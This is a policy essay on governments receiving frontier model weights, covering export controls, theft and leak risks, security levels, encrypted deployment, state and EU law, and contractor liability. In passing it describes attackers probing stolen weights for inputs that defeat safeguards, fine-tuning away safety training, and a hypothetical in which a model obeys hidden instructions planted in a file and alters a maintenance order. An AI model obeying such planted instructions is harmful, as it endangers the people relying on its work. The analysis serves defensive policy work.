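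Model weights don't wear out, and when the computers that run them do, a government may be able to buy replacements from a company unconnected to the developer. The developer's leverage comes mainly from new versions and repairs, which matter much less to a government satisfied with the version it has than to one that wants the latest model.

Suppliers may need to safeguard a model for far less time than nuclear material. Plutonium stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, so it makes sense to demand permanent safeguards. A model may stay ahead of what anyone can download for only a few years or less, and after that a secret copy gives its holder little that the public doesn't have. Controls on weights could therefore achieve much of their purpose even if they eventually failed. But they would have to work from the first day, when the model is most valuable and a copy is easiest to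 hide.

### Which conditions could work for weights

The table applies the main conditions to a government that holds readable weights. "Partly" means a contract could include the condition, but the usual check would miss a secret copy of the weights.

| Condition on weapons or nuclear exports | Does it work for weights? | What would have to support or replace the usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | Yes | Inspection of the computers, access lists and staff rules before delivery and every year after |
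| Agreed purposes | Yes, if the terms name specific acts | Logs that the operator can't alter, and an independent reader with the right clearance |
| Consent before passing the goods on | Partly | Hardware that makes a copied file useless elsewhere |
| Inventory by serial number or weight | No | A register of the machines allowed to run the model |
| Consent before enrichment or reprocessing | Partly, as consent before fine-tuning | Hash checks and repeated safety tests on the running system |
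| Conditions on anything made with the goods | Partly | Records of how the recipient trained its later models |
| Return of the goods | No | Keys that expire, or failing that, a sworn statement of deletion |
| Loss of future supplies | Yes, while the recipient wants them | Smaller penalties that the supplier is willing to use |

Of the conditions placed on exported weapons and nuclear technology, secure storage carries over best to AI models, because an inspector can judge a building and its staff without counting anything. A developer should require the inspection before delivery, while it can still withhold the weights. GAO's findings suggest that any check left until after delivery depends on officials who have other work and don't want to annoy an ally.

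Fine-tuning, like uranium enrichment, can turn a permitted item into a more dangerous one, but a rule requiring prior consent would be harder to enforce for fine-tuning. An enrichment plant is a large industrial project that foreign intelligence services have some chance of spotting, whereas fine-tuning is cheap and easy to hide. A ban on fine-tuning without consent would therefore mainly restrain honest governments. Requiring the recipient to notify the developer and retest the model after each change would still be useful, since a ministry is more likely to obey a rule that lets it do its work.

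Requiring a government to return model weights does not work, because the government can hand back every disk it received and keep a copy. Encrypting the weights with a key that expires comes closer to solving this, but the government then loses the independence that made it want the weights. The supplier also has to prevent anyone from extracting a readable copy while the model runs. Export rules for weights could require such protection before delivery, but they would do little to help find a copy that had already leaked.

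The Saudi negotiations produced a nuclear version of this compromise. According to the Arms Control Association, the deal provides for a two-year study that could lead to Americans building and operating an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. The association warns that the Saudis would still gain information. For AI, the equivalent is a data centre in the recipient's country where the developer's staff control the weights. The developer could enforce its conditions much more easily this way, but it would not be handing over the model.

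A supplier could also keep control of a separate service that the recipient relies on, but the recipient can quickly become less dependent on it. Russian forces lost access to Starlink, an American satellite internet service, in February 2026, which disrupted their command of troops in Ukraine. By the end of June they had largely recovered, according to American military intelligence cited by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. A government that lost a model's supporting database or search tool might similarly struggle for a few months and then build a substitute.

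No international body yet inspects AI models as the IAEA inspects nuclear material. A country can admit IAEA inspectors without opening its reactors to the supplier's officials. An equivalent for AI could check security, hashes and logs on behalf of both the developer and the recipient. The objection to the Saudi safeguards would apply even more strongly to it, because an undeclared copy of a model fits on a portable disk. To find one in use, inspectors would need access to any large data centre in the country, which few governments would grant. A body that inspected only declared systems could at least catch carelessness and misuse there.

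Export conditions also do not cover transfers to the developer's own government. Golden Sentry and section 123 work because the US government enforces the conditions on foreign recipients. Its embassy staff can make checks, and it can withhold future supplies. When an American developer hands model weights to the Pentagon, no outside state enforces conditions on the developer's behalf. The company can put the same conditions in its contract, but it would have to enforce them against the US government itself.

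## Keeping the weights from theft and onward transfer

A contract binds only the government that signs it, not a spy who copies the weights from a ministry's computers or a third country that secretly receives a copy. Preventing theft or secret transfer depends on how many copies exist and how well each holder guards its own.

### More copies, more places to lose one

Suppose every site that holds a model's weights has a 2% chance of losing a copy in any year (the figure is invented). Over five years, a single site has about a 10% chance of a loss. With ten sites, the chance that at least one of them loses a copy is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real sites also differ in security, and one site with a yearly risk of 20% is more dangerous than ten sites at 2%, whose combined risk in a year is about 18%. A developer that supplies many governments should therefore worry most about the government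 with the worst security.

A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, found that a leading model had already leaked beyond recovery at least once, and perhaps twice. It cites news reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both seem to have leaked through recipients the developers had chosen to trust, without anyone breaking into the developers' systems. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and somebody, apparently one of them, put the files online about a week after Meta announced the model. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

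Nobody can reverse a leak of model weights, because nobody can find and delete every copy. A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. RAND estimated that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, as anyone with a readable copy can.

A theft can also harm everyone else who uses the model. Attackers who can read the stolen weights can search unobserved on their own computers for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. They can then try those inputs on copies of the same version run by any government or company.

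### EternalBlue

In 2017 the US National Security Agency (NSA) showed that a government can lose a dangerous tool and leave a company to repair the damage. Its hacking tool EternalBlue used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows to take over computers across a network. According to The Washington Post, the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the tool had been stolen.

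Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which exploited the flaw that Microsoft had patched. On 12 May, hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

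Many victims had not installed the patch. Some organisations still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting three years earlier, so the company released an emergency patch for it too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

The NSA, one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies, lost EternalBlue, so a ministry of health could certainly lose a model. The NSA warned Microsoft late, but early enough for the company to prepare a fix before the tool became public. A handover contract should require the agency to warn the developer within hours of a suspected theft, even if it keeps the circumstances secret. At present, the pressure to report is on developers instead. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump's AI task force said on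 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models.

A stolen model would be harder to deal with than EternalBlue, which lost much of its value as people patched Windows. No patch would make a stolen model less capable. The developer could only protect particular targets, for example by retraining its current model to resist attacks the thief had worked out on the stolen one.

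### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, each based on the attackers it should stop. It consulted 32 experts and offers the levels as a guide rather than a formal standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access limits and an access log |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a check on copies |
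| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The strongest states in their top-priority operations | Extreme isolation of the weights |

The level 4 measure relies on the size of the files. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. A thief could copy them in about half an hour over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, roughly enough for text answers to a thousand people at once, the same theft would take about 230 days and use the whole connection. A handover deliberately bypasses this protection once, when a courier carries the weights out on a disk. The recipient then has to build the same limit at its own site.

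The leading developers are far below level 5. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises a December Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques.

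Progress seems slow. Two years earlier, Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met level 3. The models have since become much more valuable to thieves.

A non-profit task force with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies wants to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements. They are meant to resist an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. A developer would keep its weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, on an air-gapped network. Only approved, signed software could run there, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

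Nobody has published a security level for Venado or any other government system that holds a frontier model. Governments have some advantages over developers. The draft standard bases its building rules on those for rooms where American agencies handle intelligence, and its authors doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. But classified systems can still have serious vulnerabilities. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) cites a June Reuters report that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems.

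A developer should therefore ask for evidence about the specific site that will hold the weights, including the results of attempts to break in. From January 2027, an Illinois law will require large developers to protect their weights against theft and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A developer that carefully guards its own copy would find it hard to justify sending another to a site it had never examined.

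### American law on sending weights abroad

For a few months, the United States had a specific export rule for model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for some recipients in the United States' closest partner countries. The restrictions varied with how risky the government considered each country (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

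On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the framework. It said that the rule stifled American innovation. Its criticism of the limits on chip exports had little to do with model weights, but the withdrawal also covered 4E091, the control on weights.

That leaves no control number specifically for weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explained in June 2026. A developer could still break the law by sending weights to a forbidden recipient or for a forbidden purpose, such as certain countries' military intelligence. The Commerce Department can also tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was such a letter.

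According to the essay, letting foreigners use a model over the internet probably does not count as an export, since they never see its weights. Giving them the weights is different, because they then have the technology itself. This could count as an export even inside the United States, where the rule on "deemed exports" treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it to that person's home country. A laboratory that lets a visiting foreign scientist copy controlled weights could therefore need a licence, although the scientist can use the model there without copying them.

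Published weights are outside these controls, because American export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can obtain. The 2025 rule also exempted unpublished models that were less powerful than the best published ones. This was sensible, since a licence requirement can't keep a country from getting something it can download. The exemption for published weights also lets a developer avoid the question of who may receive its model by publishing the weights.

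### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing.

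A Chinese company could therefore let a foreign ministry use a restricted model on servers in China, but would need a licence to install the same model in the ministry's own data centre. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The Chinese draft is clearer on this point than current American law, which has no specific rule for weights and an untested theory about access. But the two have similar effects on a government that wants to run a model itself. Such a government can download a published model from either country without asking anyone. For a more capable model that the developer keeps private, it may need permission from both the developer and the developer's government.

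### The framework nobody outside can read

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system in which developers let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies.

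Adam Conner's October article lists, among the framework's open questions, whether it limits what developers may share with foreign governments. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. His August article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), quotes the June order as ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, then, the framework shouldn't be able to forbid a transfer.

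The US government's behaviour is a better guide to what would happen. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access.

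On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The reversal restored Britain's early access but settled little about handovers. The institute only wanted to test models before release, and a government that restricted such testing would presumably object more strongly to a close ally receiving the weights.

A foreign ministry should assume that an American developer will consult the US government before sending it weights, whatever the framework contains. It should ask the developer to get the US government's written approval before the ministry pays for a data centre. The approval should also cover updates, because permission to deliver one version may not extend to the next.

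### Running a model its host cannot read

Encryption offers a way to send a model abroad without giving anyone there a readable copy. Ordinary encryption protects weights while they sit on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps them protected during that step as well, by decrypting them only inside a part of the processor that the owner of the machine can't read. RAND expects it from level 4 upwards. A typical arrangement would work like this:

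1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the government, but keeps the key.
2. The government loads the encrypted file onto a machine with suitable chips. Each chip contains a secret number from the factory, which it can use to sign messages, and the chip maker vouches for the signature.
3. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs a message containing the hash and details of its own settings. This is called attestation.
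4. The developer checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved software. It won't send the key to a machine running anything else.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key so that only that chip can open it, and sends it.
6. The chip decrypts the weights in its protected memory and answers questions. It encrypts anything it passes to other chips that share the work.
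7. The key expires after an agreed time, and the chip has to prove its state again to get a new one.

On an air-gapped network, a courier could carry the signed message out and bring the key back. Both are tiny files, so security officers could inspect them. Alternatively, the developer could install a sealed device on site with enough keys for several months.

Encrypting the weights so that they can be used only with an approved chip and a key would protect them from a thief who steals the disks and from an administrator who copies the machine's ordinary memory. It would also discourage onward transfer, because a third country couldn't use the file without such a chip and a key. The recipient couldn't fine-tune the model unless the developer approved software for that. But encryption wouldn't prevent the recipient from misusing the running model, or from asking it a huge number of questions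 and training a rival model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing.

The weakest assumption is that the host won't attack the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor to isolate their memory. A state that hosts a model owns the building, can work on an attack for years and can afford to destroy a few machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between a processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation, so that an unprotected machine could pass as a protected one.

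Software can also leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could copy data out by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone, and say that current systems lack a defence against this. The tools for managing such arrangements are also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that would tie weights to particular machines, but the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

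Encrypting the weights protects them well against ordinary thieves and careless staff, but much less well against a determined host state. It suits a transfer to an ally that the developer trusts not to attack the hardware, but doesn't trust to keep others from getting the weights.

Even an allied government may refuse a sealed model, because whoever controls the keys can stop it, and the developer's government may be able to order the developer to do so. A sealed model is also harder to check, since most backdoor scanners need readable weights or access to the model's internal activity. A ministry would have to trust the supplier's software with its secrets without being able to change or fully inspect it.

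The two sides can bargain mainly over how long each key lasts. With a 30-day key, a stolen machine stops working within a month, but so does the government's whole system if the developer refuses to renew. A one-year key gives the government up to a year to find a replacement, but it also gives a thief up to a year to use the machine. The parties could also split control of renewal so that, for example, any two of the developer, the government and a neutral body could issue a key together. The developer could then no longer cut off the government on its own, though the government would still have to trust the neutral body. A state that wants to be sure its model will work without outside help during a war will still want readable weights.

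### Licensing the recipients

Another approach is to limit who gets a copy. Belfield's proposals are an ambitious version of this for chips. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI, and the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in highly secure facilities. The 2025 American rule was a simpler version that favoured close partners. A similar scheme for handovers would license particular bodies in allied states, such as a defence ministry or a national laboratory, to hold a model's weights.

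A licence would keep the number of copies small and let inspectors examine a site before delivery. As with weapons, the recipient would need consent before passing the weights on. But nobody can count the copies after delivery, so the regulator has to rely heavily on having chosen the right recipient.

The record of trusted recipients isn't encouraging. LLaMA leaked despite Meta's approval process, and Mistral's model leaked through a customer. The NSA, which would presumably have qualified for any licence, lost its EternalBlue exploit. Officials can infer something about a government's intentions from its being an ally, but very little about its computer security, so they should license individual sites rather than whole countries.

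Licensing also has a political drawback. If the United States can keep new models from Britain's testing institute for several weeks, other allies will wonder how secure a licence would be. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the June order undermined the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad and strengthened many governments' desire for AI they control. Countries that can't get a licence, or don't trust one to last, can download an open-weight model, quite possibly a Chinese one. A narrow licensing system would then protect American weights without keeping capable AI from the countries it excluded.

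Licensing is still worthwhile for the few models that are well ahead of anything published. At a minimum, the recipient should guard the weights as well as the developer does, so that the new copy isn't the easiest one to steal. Requiring a ministry to meet security level 4 while the developer remains at level 3 would do less good, since a foreign spy could steal the developer's copy instead. Recipients should get encrypted weights by default, and readable copies only if they can show why they need them.

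Each licensed copy could also carry a hidden mark that identifies its holder. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked copy of its model was watermarked. A mark can't retrieve a leaked model, and a skilled recipient might remove the mark by fine-tuning, but it would give staff at each site a reason not to leak their copy. The licence should end once comparable weights are public, as the 2025 rule's exemption in effect provided.

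## Who is legally responsible after the handover

A licence or contract settles what a developer and a government owe each other. Regulators and people the model harms are not parties to it, so what they can demand after a handover depends on legislation and liability law. Lawmakers have mostly written rules for companies that run their own models.

### California's federal exception

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A handover fits that definition, so the developer has to publish a transparency report when it hands over a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.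 A government version trained to refuse less could count as substantially modified.

After delivery, a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must still follow its published safety framework, and every developer the act covers must still report critical safety incidents. The act has no clause that ends these duties when someone else takes control of a copy of the model.

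The act nevertheless exempts much federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer therefore need not assess the risk that a lawful federal operation will use its model to kill 60 people. The exclusion does not extend to foreign governments, so a developer that supplies an allied army has more risks to assess than one that supplies the Pentagon.

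The developer must still report some incidents on a federal network, whether or not they are catastrophes. These include theft or alteration of the weights that leads to an injury, and any loss of control over the model that injures someone.

The act also does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a developer. If a contract forbids the developer from telling outsiders about events on a classified network, the developer would not have to report incidents there but would still have to publish its framework. If the contract does not mention incidents, there is no conflict and the reporting duty remains. A federal agency can therefore use the wording of the contract to decide whether the developer must report an accident to California.

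The exception may not cover developers that supply the government through another company. The military used Claude on a partner's platform, and a private contractor manages Los Alamos. A developer whose only contract is with such a company may not have a contract with a "federal government entity", which the exception requires.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. They may never discover an incident on a closed network, and the act does not require the agency to tell them about it.

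### New York and Illinois

Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The texts are the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed version, which lawmakers could still amend before final passage.

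Illinois and New York both exclude lawful federal activity from what counts as catastrophic risk, as California does. Both require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has happened. The Illinois text has no exception for federal contracts among its main provisions. New York's act covers scope and exceptions in separate sections, which a developer should check before assuming that California's exception for federal contracts also applies in New York.

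New York Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This implies that the developer still has to report. The allowance also makes reporting easier after a handover, because the developer can pass on what an agency has told it and say that it has not seen the logs.

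A government that retrains its copy of a model does not take over the developer's duties in either state, because only a "person" can be a developer. Both texts define "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization".

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor may lack the clearance to inspect a classified system, but it could still check whether the developer's safety framework covers government copies and whether the developer knows who holds them.

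California's exception for federal contracts was largely a political choice. The U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any private company unless a statute provides otherwise. It cited a wartime case in which the Court had let a state apply its milk-price rules to a company supplying soldiers on a military base. Federal secrecy law would still override a state's demand for classified details, but states could require developers to report the rest.

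### When a voluntary framework becomes binding

In California, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Any commitments in the framework about government copies are therefore legally enforceable.

The best-known safety frameworks barely cover handovers to governments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for a new review when a change, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights, means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Handing over readable weights would seem to qualify. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) provides for a safety review before external launches of models that reach its thresholds for dangerous capability. Neither version sets separate rules for a model that a government runs on its own premises.

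In its May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to document how its more dangerous models would meet its deployment standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The policy allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. Equivalent assurance would be hard to show for the Pentagon's classified networks, where Anthropic says it could not monitor Claude. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, describes the policy as a system of capability thresholds, risk reports, executive approvals and, in some cases, external review.

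A developer could also avoid the problem by exempting government copies from its framework. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but does not require the justification to be good. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.5% of the $200 million that Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could have been worth. To keep frameworks in force after a handover, a legislature would have to require each one to explain how the developer treats weights that somebody else runs.

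### A health ministry and an army in the European Union

The EU's AI Act separates a general-purpose model from the systems people build with it. The company that develops the model is its provider. The provider's duties, according to Williams and colleagues, include giving documentation to certain users and, for models that pose a systemic risk, evaluating the model and protecting it from cyberattack. A body that uses an AI system is a deployer. If the system is high-risk, for example because it helps decide who receives a public benefit, the deployer must arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs.

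Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The table shows how this applies when a health ministry and an army receive the same weights.

| Question | Health ministry | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have duties for the model? | Yes | Yes for a model it also sells to civilians; unclear for one made only for the army |
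| Does the body running the system have duties? | Yes, mainly for high-risk uses | No, if the use is exclusively military |
| Can it become a provider by retraining the model? | Yes, if it retrains heavily | Probably not, because of the exclusion |

A developer's duties under the EU AI Act can still apply to the copy of a model it gives an army, because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. The army's own exemption is also limited to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If its health service used the system to decide which civilians to treat, the act would apply to that use.

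A ministry that fine-tunes its copy of a model is unlikely to become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold for becoming one at a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original training took 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a trillion-parameter model on one pass through a billion-token archive would take 6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/5,500 of the threshold.

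The threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, since very little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. A ministry could make its model much less safe without becoming a provider, even though the original developer would have had no part in the change. Even a ministry that crossed the threshold would have a provider's duties only for its own modification. For changes below the threshold, the EU would do better to require a safety retest whenever a public body fine-tunes a powerful model.

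### An escape hatch that opened outwards

These laws do little for someone a model has already injured. The Illinois text gives injured people no right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek penalties. In the United States, an injured person would have to rely on ordinary liability law. The leading case in that law on military suppliers involved a helicopter.

On 27 April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and because other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

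In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

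The majority reasoned that designing military equipment means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that the government is immune from lawsuits over such choices. If people could sue the supplier, the supplier would pass the cost on to the government. The requirements about specifications limit the defence to features that a government officer considered. The Court added the warning requirement because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a risk to protect its contract.

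*Boyle* does not require a supplier to warn the government, but a supplier that stays silent loses the defence, which in practice amounts to a duty to warn. This duty covers only dangers the supplier knows about. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that the defence would protect a supplier even if any competent engineer would have found the defect. The problem is more serious for AI because the developer decides which tests to run, may be the only party able to run them, and has less to disclose if it skips one. Contracts should therefore name the tests that the developer must run and report.

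### A model delivered with a known flaw

Suppose a developer knows that its model obeys instructions hidden in files, as in the earlier example, but sells it to the US Army without mentioning the flaw. An adversary plants a file containing hidden instructions, the model alters a maintenance order, and a soldier is hurt when her vehicle's brakes fail.

A service member injured in the accident generally can't sue the government, because federal law bars claims for injuries in the course of military service. She can sue the developer, which cannot use the *Boyle* defence because it didn't warn the government about the flaw. She would still have to prove her case under state law, including that the flaw caused the accident.

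A warning alone would not protect the developer either. The Supreme Court made this clearer in *Hencely* in April 2026. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for the military contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. An injured soldier sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber, and the Army had found the company primarily responsible. The Court let the case continue by six votes to three, explaining that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing at issue. Contractors generally have no protection if the government bought a stock product or did not mention the defect in its specifications.

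The table applies this reasoning to AI. No court has to follow it, since neither case concerned software.

| What caused the harm | Would *Boyle* protect the developer? |
|---|---|
| A flaw in the standard commercial model | Probably not, even after a warning, because no official chose the flaw |
| The loss of a safeguard that the Army ordered removed after reading the developer's warning | Probably, if the order was precise and the developer followed it |
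| The developer's staff ignored alerts from a classifier they had agreed to monitor | Probably not, because they departed from their instructions, as Fluor allegedly did |
| The Army's own fine-tuning | The developer may not need the defence, if it can show that the fine-tuning was to blame |

The case of the ignored alerts creates a bad incentive. OpenAI has agreed to run safeguards for the Pentagon, and could be liable if its staff run them negligently. A developer that only delivers a model has fewer ways to be negligent. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defence contractors are likely to reconsider their approach to risk and pricing after *Hencely*. AI developers might respond by monitoring less.

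It could also be very hard to prove whose work caused the harm. Boyle's father separately claimed that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the flight controls, but he lost that claim on appeal because he had not shown that Sikorsky's repair, rather than the Navy's work, was responsible. A soldier injured by a fine-tuned model would have the same problem, and most of the evidence would be on a classified network. If the Army kept a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, experts could give both versions the same input many times and compare how often each failed.

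### Can a trained model have precise specifications?

An official who approves a file of weights has not considered the behaviour they produce, even though the weights are in one sense an extremely precise specification, because they fix every number in the model. Sikorsky's customer, by contrast, could see from a drawing which way the hatch opened.

Most contracts for models probably resemble an example the Court gave in *Boyle*. The government orders an air conditioner and specifies how much it should cool, but not how to build it. The manufacturer can meet the contract and include a safety feature that state law requires, so it has no defence if it leaves the feature out. A developer whose contract requires accurate summaries of intelligence reports can likewise protect the model against hidden text.

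An agency could specify parts of a model much more precisely by listing the tasks the model must not refuse, the subjects to leave out of the training data, the tools the model may use and the actions that need human approval. It could also set a maximum error rate on an agreed test, but that would be harder to use as a defence.

Suppose the contract allows the model to misidentify 1 vehicle in 100 on the test, and the delivered version misidentifies 1 in 200. It later mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher, and the resulting strike kills people. The developer would argue that officials had accepted some errors. That would be a good argument if officials had seen the results for ambulances and decided to use the model anyway. But if the test contained no ambulances, no official considered this danger, and the developer should not have that defence.

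Precise specifications would therefore benefit both sides, because they would protect the developer from liability for choices the government actually made and require officials to examine those choices before signing. They would also discourage vague demands for a model that rarely refuses, since a developer that followed one could not be sure the defence would apply.

### Federal promises to pay

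A developer that could still be held liable after the handover may ask the government for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets certain agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. OpenAI has not said whether it has an indemnity for its Pentagon work.

At Los Alamos, a different law, the Price-Anderson Act, might apply. It requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its contractors for nuclear accidents, and the protection extends to others who may be liable. OpenAI could therefore be covered if o3 contributed to such an accident, but not if the model's advice caused another kind of harm.

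The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress has already shielded contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests and could pass a similar law in response to *Hencely*. Congress could also limit protection to contractors that follow specific government commands.

Any new protection should keep the warning requirement from *Boyle*. If the government paid even for accidents caused by flaws the developer had concealed, the developer would have less reason to disclose flaws. The *Boyle* defence depends on specifications that the United States approved, so a developer that supplies a foreign buyer, such as an allied ministry, will probably ask the buyer to take on some of the risk through an indemnity.

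### Should responsibility follow control?

Much of this law reflects the principle that people should answer for the decisions they control. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, applies this principle to open-weight models. Developers would answer for training and releasing a model, those who build products with it would answer for its permissions and tools, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers each have their own duties.

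On this view, a government that decides how to run and change a model takes over most of the responsibility for it. Wang reaches a similar conclusion about companies that use AI. A provider may know the model best, he argues, but it doesn't know the customer's legal obligations or what a particular action could cost. Final authority over an action should belong to whoever authorises it and bears the consequences. (Wang works in industry and argues for a governance system that he proposed in earlier work.)

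Legal liability gives governments less reason to be careful than it gives companies. A bank that lets an AI agent make a bad payment loses money and may have to compensate its customer. An army that misuses a model may be immune from lawsuits, and the people harmed may live in another country. Giving the army authority over the model is still sensible, since elected leaders should control the army, but courts, legislatures and inspectors have to do more to make sure it is careful.

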